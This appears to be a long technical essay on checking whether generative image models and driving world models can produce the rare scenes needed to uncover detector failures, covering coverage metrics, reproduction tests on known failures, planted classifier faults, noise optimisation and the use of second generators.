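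Räisä and colleagues left out measures that produce a curve instead of a single number. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) works with such curves, which show every attainable combination of precision and recall. A curve holds more information than a single number, but it still doesn't show a tester which objects are missing.

### Comparing the contents by category

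In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried to identify which objects were missing from generated images. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to label each pixel with one of 336 classes, then compared the average number of pixels each class occupied in the two sets.

WGAN-GP, a GAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN drew enough of those but too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN, trained on photographs of churches, left out people, cars and fences. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since people were more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the model left out people more.

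Bau and colleagues also summarised the differences in a *Fréchet Segmentation Distance*, which uses the FID formula with pixel counts in place of features:

| Compared with real bedrooms | Fréchet Segmentation Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much of the distance comes from sampling alone. Few published scores include this baseline, though any team with enough real images can calculate it by splitting them into two sets and measuring the distance between the sets.

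To see what happened to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues took photographs that contained them and looked for the closest images the generator could make. Large human figures disappeared completely instead of being drawn badly, and the scene looked as if nobody had been standing there. So someone who checks generated street scenes for visible flaws could look through thousands of them and never suspect that the generator leaves out pedestrians close to the camera.

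### Why an omission in the later layers is enough

Finding the closest image was difficult. Progressive GAN has 15 layers, and a direct search for the right latent failed even on images that the GAN had produced. If a person disappeared from such a reconstruction, the cause could have been either the generator or the search.

Bau and colleagues solved an easier problem, which they call *layer inversion*. They split the generator G into its early layers and its later layers, G_f, and searched for the numbers that pass from one part to the other. The early layers can produce only some of these numbers, but the search may use others. Every image that the whole generator can make must come out of the later layers, so

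range of G ⊆ range of G_f

If no input makes the later layers draw the person, no latent can make the whole generator draw the person either.

The method first trained a small network to undo each layer of the generator. Chained together, these networks gave a first guess at the latent. The method then adjusted the outputs of the early layers to bring the final image closer to the photograph, with a penalty for large changes. On 100 generated images, it recovered the original with an accuracy above 99%, so when a person was missing from the reconstruction of a real photograph, the method was probably not the cause.

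A failed search is strong evidence that the generator can't draw an object, but not quite a proof, because the search may miss an input that works. The penalty also keeps the search close to what the early layers normally produce. Finding an input that works doesn't show that the generator can draw the object either, since the later layers may draw something that the whole generator can't. To show that it can, a tester needs a latent that produces the object.

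### Diffusion models and driving models

Layer inversion adds little for latent diffusion models, because encoding and decoding a real image already tests their decoder. Comparing the contents of generated and real images works for any generator.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made such a comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 real images with captions and had each model draw a new image from every caption. Instead of a fixed list of classes, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each image's features as a mixture of a few concepts. It had learned 32,000 concepts from data, without anyone naming them in advance. For each concept they calculated

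δ = weight in generated images / (weight in generated images + weight in real images)

A δ of 0.5 means the concept is equally prominent in both sets. They called a concept suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if above 0.9.

All four models suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees. Rare concepts tended to have larger errors, as the account of training losses would predict. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 between their δ values. The correlations between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other two models were lower, at 0.41 and 0.46, so a second generator from a different family could fill some of the gaps. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three models drew.

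It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparison like this for a driving world model, but a team with its own recordings can make one. Conditioning complicates the comparison a little, because a model given boxes from real drives will generate about the right number of cars just by following them. Categories that the controls don't specify, such as umbrellas, prams, animals and loads on trucks, are more informative.

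### How many different images a generator makes

A generator may draw trucks often enough and still have only a few of them in its repertoire. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimate the number of distinct images with the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a generator can make N equally likely images, then in a sample of s images

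chance of a duplicate ≈ 1 − exp(−s² / 2N)

The tester generates s images, has a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any are near-duplicates. The tester repeats this with other samples to find the sample size s at which duplicates appear half the time. N is then roughly s².

Samples of about 400 faces from DCGAN, an early GAN trained on CelebA's portraits, contained duplicates half the time. That suggests DCGAN can produce about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the dataset. The duplicates weren't copies of training photographs, so a check for memorised images would have missed the problem. For another GAN, trained on CIFAR-10, samples of only 50 cars contained duplicates half the time, which suggests it can produce about 2,500 different cars. CIFAR-10 contains 6,000.

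This test needs especially few samples for rare scenes. If a generator only repeats six recordings of an overturned truck, a sample of four images of that scene will contain a repeat 72% of the time. The test uses no real images, so it can't show what is missing from the generator's output. A generator could produce millions of different streets but no overturned trucks.

The estimate assumes that all images are about equally likely. If one image makes up 10% of the output, duplicates are likely to turn up within 20 samples however varied the rest is. Arora and Zhang also couldn't apply the test to a VAE, because its faces were too blurry to tell apart. *GAIT* (2019) describes an automatic version that counts two images as duplicates if they are closer than a set distance. For handwritten digits, the distance was tuned until real data gave an estimate of about ten, the number of different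 digits. The choice of distance therefore determines whether the test counts individual images or kinds of image.

### What the reference images and networks leave out

Most of these measurements rely on a network to extract features from the images. If the network gives upright and overturned trucks nearly the same features, the scores will hardly change when the overturned ones are missing. The detector may also confuse the two, particularly if it uses the same encoder. Naeem and colleagues found that ImageNet features can give odd results on data unlike ordinary photographs. For handwritten digits and spectrograms, even a network with random weights gave more sensible results. Lidar scans may have the same problem. A team can test its feature extractor by removing a known kind of scene from one of two real sets, as in the truck experiment, and checking whether the score changes.

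A segmenter can count only the classes it was trained on, so it gives an unfamiliar object one of those labels. It also counts an overturned truck the same as an upright one. Learned concepts don't depend on a fixed list of classes, but Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method will miss whatever the underlying image encoder represents poorly.

The reference set may also lack the scene. If an event occurs in one image in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 independent images contain no example is

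0.99999^10,000 ≈ 90%

If an event is missing from both the real images and the generated ones, no score will drop. For an event that appears in 1 in 100,000 images, the 3/q rule says a team needs about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of having at least one example. For the same chance of having the six examples that the coverage score requires at k = 5, it needs about 1.05 million. Frames from the same drive aren't independent, so the 28,130 frames in the nuScenes training set offer closer to 700 chances to capture a rare event.

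Collecting rare scenes on purpose makes it easier to measure how well a generator covers them. A team with 200 real photographs of overturned trucks can compare them with 200 that the generator produces on request, and measure coverage within that group so that ordinary traffic doesn't mask the result. This only works for kinds of scenes that someone has already thought of.

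## Test whether the generator can reproduce known failures

Coverage scores weight every real image equally, but a search for failures depends on the small share of scenes that the detector gets wrong. To check those scenes directly, a tester can collect failures that have already happened on the road and try to reproduce each one with the generator. The share reproduced is an estimate of the share of all failures that the generator can produce.

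### The reproduction test

1. Collect real scenes on which the detector failed. Keep every drive they come from out of the generator's training, including any later fine-tuning.
2. Work out which features of each scene made the detector fail.
3. Request each scene from the generator with the controls, guidance, filters and number of attempts that the search will use.
4. Check whether the decisive features appear, and run the detector on the result.
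5. Report the share of failures reproduced and the number tested.

The second step is to find out which details of the scene caused the failure. If the detector missed a pedestrian holding an umbrella, the tester can paint out the umbrella in the real photograph and run the detector again. If it now finds the pedestrian, the umbrella caused the miss, and the generated scene has to include one that hides about as much of the person, though the shop in the background can look different. The tester should use the version of the detector that originally failed, because the team may have trained later versions on these scenes.

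If the starting frame given to a driving world model already shows an overturned truck, the model only has to keep drawing it, so the test can't show whether the model could generate the truck itself. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in its test of the driving world model Vista by using 100 recorded scenes in which a particular event happened after the start of the clip.

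The result also depends on how the search uses the generator. In another experiment, Seo and colleagues took 100 recorded failures of a robot arm and gave a world model the starting images and the arm's movements. Generating from random noise reproduced the failure in 54% of cases, and optimising the noise towards the recorded failure raised this to 94%. A team whose search draws random noise should therefore use random noise in the reproduction test too. Even then, the result is closer to an upper limit on what the search can find, because the test starts from a known failure and the search does not.

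A generator may also follow its controls imperfectly. The world model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* moved vehicles sideways by about 96% of the distance their boxes specified, and pedestrians by about 84%. So a pedestrian who should end up in front of the car might stop just short of its path.

### How to judge a match

A detector error on the generated scene doesn't prove that the generator has reproduced the failure. *Synscapes* (2018) points out that a detector may miss a pedestrian in a synthetic image because the image looks artificial, and might handle the identical real scene correctly. To rule this out, the tester can generate the scene again without the feature thought to have caused the failure. For example, if the detector still misses a pedestrian after the umbrella is removed, the umbrella wasn't the cause.

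It also helps to know how often the detector fails on generated versions of easy scenes. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) describes such a comparison, using paired real and simulated images of cones in a laboratory. A detector trained on real images did about equally well on both, while one trained on simulated images gave widely different results on the two. The tester therefore has to make the comparison with the detector under test.

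When a feature varies by degree, the tester can compare trends instead of single images. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) reports that no existing dataset had real scenes labelled precisely enough to match its synthetic ones. For one feature, occlusion, the researchers made a substitute by cutting cars out of real photographs and placing one in front of another. As occlusion increased, model performance changed in much the same way on these composites and on the generated images, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

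If a match is doubtful, a team can also rebuild the generated scene in reality. *3DB* (2021) did this with household objects. For each object, it physically recreated five simulated scenes that a vision model got wrong and five that it got right, then checked whether the model got the same ones right and wrong again. This is practical for a traffic cone with a jacket draped over it, but hardly for an overturned truck.

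With 30 failures and 20 attempts at each, someone has to review 600 results. A vision-language model can sort them first. Seo and colleagues asked one whether the requested event happened in a video and calculated

score = ln P("yes") − ln P("no")

They found the standard model unreliable on driving scenes, so they used a version trained further on driving videos. They also warn that an optimiser can raise the score without meaningfully changing the video. If the search optimises this score, a person or a different model should make the final decision.

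### Why reconstructing an image is not enough

It's tempting to skip the prompts and test the generator by inversion. With a deterministic diffusion sampler, a program can run the steps backwards from a real image to the noise that would produce it, then run them forwards again. If the overturned truck comes back intact, it is in the generator's range. But according to Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, nearly every image the decoder can output is in the range. (Layer inversion has a similar limit for GANs.)

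A search has to find suitable noise without having the image. Vista's noise consists of 921,600 numbers, and its length as a vector is almost always within 3 of 960. Seo and colleagues restrict their optimiser to noise within this range. They also penalise correlations between the numbers and uneven strength across spatial frequencies, because noise of the right length can still contain patterns that random noise almost never has.

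They showed why this matters with a simulated car that steers the wrong way 20% of the time. Because they knew the simulation's rules, they could calculate which drives might end in a failure. When they optimised the noise without these limits, the world model also produced failures on many drives that couldn't fail. So if a scene appears only with such unusual noise, that is weak evidence that a properly constrained search could produce it.

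Even noise that passes all these checks may work only for one exact image. A tester can find out by blending it with fresh random noise:

new noise = √(1 − s²) × encoded noise + s × fresh noise

This keeps the noise's length typical. At s = 0 the result is the reconstruction, and at s = 1 it is an ordinary random sample. If the truck usually remains in the image until s reaches 0.8, many different noises produce it, and a search has a better chance of finding one. If it disappears at 0.1, the encoded noise was largely specific to that photograph.

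### One hundred crashes

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, from November 2026, reports a test much like this for crashes. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings from an accident collection called MM-AU, each ending with the recording car in a collision. They gave three world models a frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, but no information about what other road users would do. Each model generated one 25-frame video per scene, and people judged whether it showed a collision.

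Two of the models, Vista and GEM, were existing driving world models. The third was the researchers' own "neutral world model", which they trained on routine driving from nuScenes and accident videos from MM-AU, in roughly equal parts. In training, they gave extra weight to the parts of the image that show other road users. To measure false collisions, they ran all three models on clips without crashes.

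| Model | Collisions when started 0.5 seconds before impact | 95% interval | False collisions on 50 uneventful MM-AU clips | False collisions on 100 nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 5–16% | 2% | At most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 7–20% | 2% | At most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 78–91% | 8% | At most 1% |

Vista and GEM did not reproduce most of the crashes even when the video started half a second before impact, which leaves little time for anything else to happen. They produced even fewer crashes when the video started 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds before impact.

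Most often, the car left its given path, for example by stopping before the conflict. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, either because both moved at the same speed or because the scene froze or became incoherent. These two outcomes made up nearly two thirds of the scenes for each model. In roughly another quarter, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide, but in Vista's version the van disappears, and in GEM's the car stops.

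The researchers call the cause *survivorship bias*. Drivers got out of nearly all the dangerous situations in the driving logs, so a model trained on the logs learns to predict that danger ends well. *ReSim* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that the training data is mostly ordinary human driving and leaves out bad driving and its consequences. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency beyond video models, in models that predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. A pedestrian in the planned path might vanish, and a lawn in the path might turn into asphalt.

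The neutral model was responding mainly to the situation in the scene, rather than producing a crash whenever it was given MM-AU footage. About 80% of its training samples from that collection ended in a crash, but it produced a collision on only four of 50 uneventful MM-AU clips (8%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 19%).

The neutral model probably also benefited from familiarity with the footage. The test videos were new to it, but it had trained on thousands of clips from the same collection. MM-AU has no measured vehicle paths, so the researchers estimated them from the video, both for training the neutral model and for the test. Vista most often avoided a crash by leaving the given path, and some of those cases may reflect trouble with unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the path-estimation software came from the GEM project, and GEM still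 produced only 12% of the crashes.

Seo and colleagues make a closer comparison, between the original Vista and a version they trained further on crash footage. The original couldn't produce collisions even when they optimised its noise to cause them, and it scored lower than the retrained version did with random noise. The retrained version had the advantage of familiar footage, but the comparison shows that unlucky noise wasn't the only reason the original produced no crashes.

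That matters because the test with 100 crashes used only one sample per scene. If Vista had a 9% chance of generating a collision in every scene, 32 samples per scene would produce at least one collision in about 95% of the scenes. If it always generated a collision in nine scenes and never in the other 91, more samples wouldn't help. The noise optimisation suggests the second case, although it ran for only 20 steps and could have missed collisions.

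People judged the outcomes by eye. The researchers hid the models' names and shuffled the videos, which guards against favouritism, but the judges still had to decide whether two vehicles touched in a short, low-resolution clip.

For perception testers, the study's main limitation is that it didn't test a detector, and a crash isn't a detector error. A detector may work perfectly throughout a crash and fail on a quiet street. Still, a world model that avoids crashes also leaves out the views that come with them, such as the side of a van filling the frame, so a search that relies on this model can't be used to test how a detector handles those views.

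### Planted faults

A team with a good detector may have few known failures to test. It can plant a fault in a copy of the detector and see whether the search finds it. If one person plants the fault and another runs the search, the second person won't know what to look for. The exercise also tests the filters and the people who review the results.

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) planted eight faults in image classifiers. Each fault made the classifier distinguish two similar classes by an irrelevant feature. To plant one, they trained the classifier on several hundred ImageNet photographs with misleading labels, such as "palace" for any palace or castle under a clear sky and "castle" for any under a cloudy one. They then used other photographs to check that the classifier had learned the rule.

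Their search used BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. It started with a generated palace that the classifier recognised and adjusted the outputs of the GAN's early layers until the classifier labelled the image a castle. They counted the test as revealing the fault if the sky had visibly clouded over. They generated 200 tests per classifier, half from palace to castle and half from castle to palace, and each took less than a minute.

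| Planted rule | Tests revealing it, from first class to second | From second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
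| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if there are none | 69% | 11% |

Most other test methods of the time changed the pixels of real photographs only slightly, but clouding over a sky takes much larger changes. Dunn and colleagues measured 1,000 generated tests, and all of them exceeded the usual limits on pixel changes. They therefore argue that those methods would never reveal these faults.

They also checked whether the two approaches find different faults in an ordinary classifier, EfficientNet-B4. They ran its failing tests on two other classifiers hardened against small pixel changes, which classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-based tests correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the generated ones. The hardening apparently protected less against the faults that the generative search found.

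Dunn and colleagues also write that tests that change one fixed feature, such as adding artificial fog, couldn't detect the planted faults. This seems too strong for some of the rules. Turning down the colours would probably expose the rule about alps, and mirroring the image would expose the one about mugs.

The rule about oranges and lemons is the most useful for judging what a generator can produce. The search often removed leaves from oranges but rarely added them to lemons, and Dunn and colleagues think the likely reason is that BigGAN seldom generates lemons surrounded by leaves. But the classifier may instead have learned a different cue that tends to occur with leaves, which could also explain a low percentage. Real photographs of lemons with leaves can help distinguish these explanations. If the classifier labels them oranges, and stops doing so when someone paints out the leaves,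 it has the fault, and the generator is the more likely reason the search rarely added leaves to lemons.

Planted faults are probably easier for a generator to reproduce than natural ones. Planting a fault this way requires hundreds of pictures of the feature, and BigGAN had learned from the same ImageNet collection, in which snow, clouds and leaves are common. Natural failures are more likely to involve blind spots that the generator shares with the model being tested.

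Natural faults can also be harder to recognise. When Dunn and colleagues searched EfficientNet-B4 for failures without planting a fault, they found at least 200 failing tests for every pair of classes, but the images didn't reveal a simple rule. A person choosing a fault to plant will pick one they can name, and a tester can put that name in a prompt.

A team can make the test harder by planting faults that involve things missing from the generator's data. For example, it could photograph a few hundred staged scenes with mobility scooters and train a copy of the detector to ignore the scooters. If the search finds only the faults involving snow and umbrellas, which the data does include, it hasn't shown that it can find these harder ones.

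Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that GANs can leave out parts of the data, but argue that a generator need only cover enough to reveal some faults. This is a good defence of a search that finds faults, but it doesn't help a team whose search has found none.

### When 21 of 30 failures come back

Suppose a team has 30 held-out failures from 30 different drives. It gives the generator 20 attempts at each one and sorts the results:

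| | Detector fails | Detector succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive features appear | 21 | 3 |
| Decisive features missing | 4 | 2 |

The generator reproduced 21 of the 30 failures, or 70%. Counting every detector error as a reproduced failure would wrongly give 25. In the three cases at the top right, the generator drew the right kind of scene but made it too easy for the detector, perhaps by drawing the umbrella a little higher. The team should look closely at these cases, because more attempts or weaker guidance might reproduce the failures.

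Thirty is a small sample. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the share reproduced, n is the number of failures and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the generator reproduces 21 of 30 known failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 52% to 83%. With 70 of 100, it would run from 60% to 78%. With 30 of 30, the true share could still be as low as 89%. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so repeated frames of one vehicle should count only once, as with the tree-hauling trucks.

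The interval accounts only for sampling error among failures like these. The team wants to know about failures that nobody has found yet, and for those 70% is probably too high. This is because known failures are ones that somebody has noticed and recorded, which favours common kinds of scene, and a generator tends to be better at common scenes too.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure. Twenty are fairly common, with a 90% chance that the team has recorded each one, and the generator can reproduce 85% of them. The other 80 are rare, with a 10% chance of being on record, and the generator can reproduce 35% of them. The team would then know of about 26 kinds:

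- Known kinds: 18 common and 8 rare, of which the generator can reproduce (0.85 × 18 + 0.35 × 8) / 26 ≈ 70%.
- Unknown kinds: 2 common and 72 rare, of which it can reproduce (0.85 × 2 + 0.35 × 72) / 74 ≈ 36%.

These numbers are invented, and the bias could be smaller or run the other way. A team that logs only its strangest failures might have a collection that is harder to reproduce than average. But most fleets record far more ordinary streets than strange ones, so a team interpreting a search that found no failures should expect the generator to be able to produce less than 70% of unknown failures.

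Failures discovered after the search can give a fairer estimate. The team keeps the generator and its settings unchanged and runs the reproduction test on each scene where the detector fails on the road in a new way. The rarest failures will be missing for a long time, because they still have to occur and be noticed, but a year of new failures would be a better guide than the original 30.

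## Extend what the generator can produce

Suppose a generator does not reproduce nine of a team's 30 known failures. The team can switch to a generator with broader training, train the current one on the missing scenes, search its noise more efficiently, add a second generator, or get the scenes from another source. These remedies differ in cost and in which failures they recover.

### Broad pretraining

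When Waymo announced its world model in February 2026, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. If an event happens once in a billion miles, there is an 82% chance that the cars never encountered it. But Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so the same event happens about 3,000 times a year in the US, and people sometimes film it. Genie 3, the general model that Waymo's is built on, may have learned from videos of scenes that the fleet never recorded.

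Training the generator on videos from outside the fleet also helps with blind spots it would otherwise share with the detector. If the detector learned only from fleet data, the generator may be able to produce things that were missing from the detector's training. Because Waymo's model produces lidar data as well as camera images, a tester can simulate how an elephant would appear to both sensors.

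Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained *GAIA-2*, a driving world model from the British company Wayve, on about 25 million two-second clips of fleet data from the UK, the US and Germany, or some 13,900 hours. If tree-hauling trucks were as rare there as in the recordings of Cheng and colleagues, there would be about a 70% chance that the clips contained none. Russell and colleagues balanced the clips so that combinations of conditions, such as weather and road type, were well represented, but balancing can't add anything the cars didn't record.

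GAIA-2 creates dangerous scenes by giving the controls unusual values. It steers the car into oncoming traffic, or places boxes so that another vehicle brakes suddenly. In one example, the car slows down as it veers across the road and the oncoming vehicle swerves out of its way, avoiding a collision much as in the crash test of Vista and GEM. For difficult scenes, GAIA-2 also uses guidance at strengths from 2 to 20, which can suppress less typical versions of a scene. The paper measures realism and how closely the video follows its boxes, but it presents the rare scenes only as examples and doesn't measure how many kinds the model covers.

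Waymo's showcase has the same limitation. A clip of an elephant shows that the model can generate an elephant on request, but not how many attempts that took or how varied the elephants are. Elephants and tornadoes are also fairly easy choices, because they are common in videos though rare on roads. A truck carrying whole trees, or a road-closure sign turned half away from traffic, would be a harder test. Waymo could measure coverage by asking outsiders to list 200 hazards in advance, generating 20 scenes for each, and reporting in how many scenes people recognise the hazard.

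Further training on driving data may also undo some of the benefit. Vista started from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model, and still reproduced only nine of the 100 crashes. Genie 3 is newer and more capable and may retain more, but a team would have to test that, and repeat the test whenever the base model changes. Google DeepMind has already released a successor. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists advanced physics and natural human motion among the model's features, but neither guarantees that the new model covers everything the old one did.

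### A flooded cul-de-sac and a flooded road

One of Waymo's February clips shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. According to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on April 20, slowed down and drove into the water, injuring nobody.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles running the affected software. On faster roads, these vehicles might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

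It isn't public whether Waymo had simulated such a case before April, so the recall doesn't establish that its world model lacked the scene. The system had detected the water, so a search that looked only for undetected hazards would have counted the scene as a success, however good the generator was. To find this failure, a team would have had to test the whole driving system and count any run where the car didn't stop as a failure.

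The recall shows the difference between a category of scene and a specific combination of conditions that causes a failure. Waymo's model can generate floods, but the defect involved flood water on a faster road, so a test in which the car stops safely in a flooded cul-de-sac would not reveal it. Flooding led to a different failure in November, when Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

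A second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, is closer to a perception failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix didn't recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Traffic cones are one of the ten object classes in nuScenes, so a tester could easily have considered them covered.

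A tester can search for combinations by listing the factors that might change the result and crossing their values. Waymo's announcement shows six times of day and five kinds of weather. Adding 30 hazards and ten kinds of road would give 9,000 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer scenes, though at least 300, because hazards and roads alone form 300 pairs. Such a set would include a flood on a fast road, but could miss a failure that happens only when the flooded fast road is also dark.

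### Training on the missing scenes

When a team knows what the generator cannot produce, it can train the generator on examples. A few clips were enough to adapt M4World to tree-hauling trucks, and accident footage probably accounts for much of the neutral world model's success with crashes. The amount of training varies a lot. M4World needed a few hundred steps on a small add-on, while Seo and colleagues trained Vista on a mixture of ordinary driving and collisions for 13,750 steps of 256 examples each.

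Developers can simulate events when there is too little real footage of them. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a report from the Chinese carmaker's research team, argues that collecting more ordinary video isn't enough, because it so rarely contains collisions and emergency manoeuvres. The report describes supplementing that video with web video and with crashes and other extreme events made in hand-built simulators. In one set of simulated drives, the test car behaves badly, and in another, a car next to it does.

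The simulated drives covered only certain traffic situations, so the team also used an existing video model to add hazards to scenes based on 10,000 real clips. For each new video, they chose the road, traffic, weather, visibility, hazard and course of events independently, then checked that the combination made physical sense. This is a good way to get combinations that driving logs lack. However, these videos will lack anything the video model can't generate. The team's quality filters also remove badly blurred, very dark or overexposed clips, and detectors often have trouble in those conditions.

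A generator adapted to a handful of clips may also copy them, a risk that Merger and Goldt describe. A tester should check that the adapted generator can show the truck in other light, at other distances and from other angles.

A team also has to test the generator on failures that were not used to adapt it. If the team adapts the generator to all 30 known failures and the generator then reproduces all 30, the team has learned almost nothing about whether it can produce unknown ones. The team could instead adapt the generator to 15 of the failures and count how many of the other 15 it reproduces before and after training. If that count rises, the generator can produce more failures than just those it was trained on. If only the 15 training cases improve, the team should expect the generator to keep missing most of the others.

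### Optimising the starting noise

A tester can also leave the generator as it is and look for better noise. StressDream, which Seo and colleagues introduced in June 2026, generates a video from random noise and asks a vision-language model whether a described event happens in it. It then adjusts the noise to raise the score and generates the video again:

new noise = noise + η × (β × gradient of the event score + gradient of the plausibility terms)

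Here η is the step size and β sets the weight of the event score. The plausibility terms are the limits described earlier, which keep the noise similar to ordinary random noise. Calculating the exact effect of the noise on the event score would require working backwards through all 50 denoising steps. StressDream approximates this effect with the gradient of the event score with respect to the finished video.

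Seo and colleagues compared 20 optimisation steps with the best of 40 random samples on five examples of long-tail events, including a pedestrian crossing, a traffic light changing and a collision. Another model, Gemini 3.0, scored how well each video matched the description, and the optimised videos scored higher than the best random ones.

This is encouraging, but the test is small. Forty random samples have a 95% chance of including an event only if it has at least a 7% chance of appearing in each sample, so beating them doesn't show that the method can produce a one-in-a-million scene. Pedestrians crossing and lights changing are also common on real roads. Someone had to describe each event in advance, so the method doesn't help with hazards nobody has thought of.

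The optimiser also explores only a small region. Two random noise vectors for Vista are typically about 1,360 apart, and Seo and colleagues report that the optimised noise stays much closer to its starting point. They suggest drawing several random samples, then optimising the best ones. Current driving world models take several minutes to generate a video. At five minutes per video, 20 optimisation steps take 100 minutes, and 1,000 starting scenes would take 69 days on one machine, not counting the extra time for the gradients.

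Optimisation can't produce events that the generator never learned, such as collisions in the original Vista, so it also helps diagnose why a scene is missing. If it recovers the scene with ordinary-looking noise, the generator can produce the scene and the search needs to be more thorough. If it fails from many starting points, the team probably needs new training data or another generator.

For a perception test, it is safer to optimise for the event first, such as an overturned truck, then vary the scene and see when the detector fails. Zarei and colleagues replaced the event score with the detector's loss, but with that objective the optimiser may find an odd texture that confuses the detector before it finds the truck.

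### Adding a second generator

A second generator with different training data can fill some of the gaps, provided that the team keeps the failures that either generator finds. Methods that combine simulators often keep only the failures that the simulators share. For example, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) introduces MultiSim, which looks for failures that occur in several simulators at once.

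One study tested three lane-keeping systems in three hand-built simulators and found that the simulators often give different results. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. MultiSim runs each road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car does similarly badly in both. It gives low priority to failures that occur in only one, because the simulator itself may have caused them.

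Sorokin and colleagues call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators. By that measure, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. This makes MultiSim's failures more trustworthy, but the definition doesn't require anyone to have seen them on a road.

A search for missing failures needs the *union*, which is everything that at least one generator finds. Suppose a detector has 100 kinds of failure. Generator A can produce 60 of them, and generator B can produce 50, 40 of which A can also produce. Each search also reports 30 false alarms, three of which appear in both searches.

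| What the team keeps | Real failures | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Whatever A or B finds | 70 | 57 | 55% |
| Only what both find | 40 | 3 | 93% |

If the team keeps only the failures on which A and B agree, it has less to review but loses a third of the failures A would have found alone. The team also can't find more failures this way than B can produce, however good A is.

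Agreement is still useful for deciding what to review first. When the detector fails on A's scene but not on B's, a team should check whether B drew the decisive features. If it did, the disagreement is some evidence against A's failure. If B can't draw the scene, the disagreement is not evidence either way. This problem hardly arises in MultiSim, because every simulator can run the same road, but it will be common with learned generators.

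To choose a second generator, the team should test candidates on the failures that the current one can't reproduce. If a candidate reproduces four of the nine, the two generators together can produce 25 of the 30. A candidate that reproduces only two of the nine adds less, even if it reproduces 23 of the 30 on its own. Checking which base model each product uses also helps, since two driving world models built on the same general video model may share many gaps.

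### Sources outside the generator

In a hand-built simulator, testers can create a rare scene directly, however improbable it is. If a tester places an overturned truck across two lanes, it appears in every run with an exact label. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a set of driving videos made this way because real recordings contain too much ordinary cruising. The developers describe a scenario in words, and a program builds many variations of it in NVIDIA's Omniverse simulator. The scenarios include emergency vehicles, sudden cut-ins and pedestrians who cross in unusual ways. Someone still has to choose the scenarios and model the objects in them, and the detector may fail only because the images look artificial.

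Staged tests avoid that problem because the camera records a real object. On a closed track, a team can park a borrowed mobility scooter, drape a jacket over a traffic cone or turn a closure sign to an awkward angle. Each scene takes much longer to set up than a generated one, so staging works best for a short list of scenes that the generators can't produce or whose generated versions gave doubtful results.

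Other people's recordings can also supply rare events that the generator would otherwise have to invent. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns a video from a single dashcam into the six camera views of a test vehicle. A program estimates the camera's path and maps the footage onto the other views. For the rear views it uses earlier frames, which show what the car has since passed. A diffusion model fills in the rest. Waymo's model can also convert ordinary video into camera and lidar data for Waymo's own sensors.

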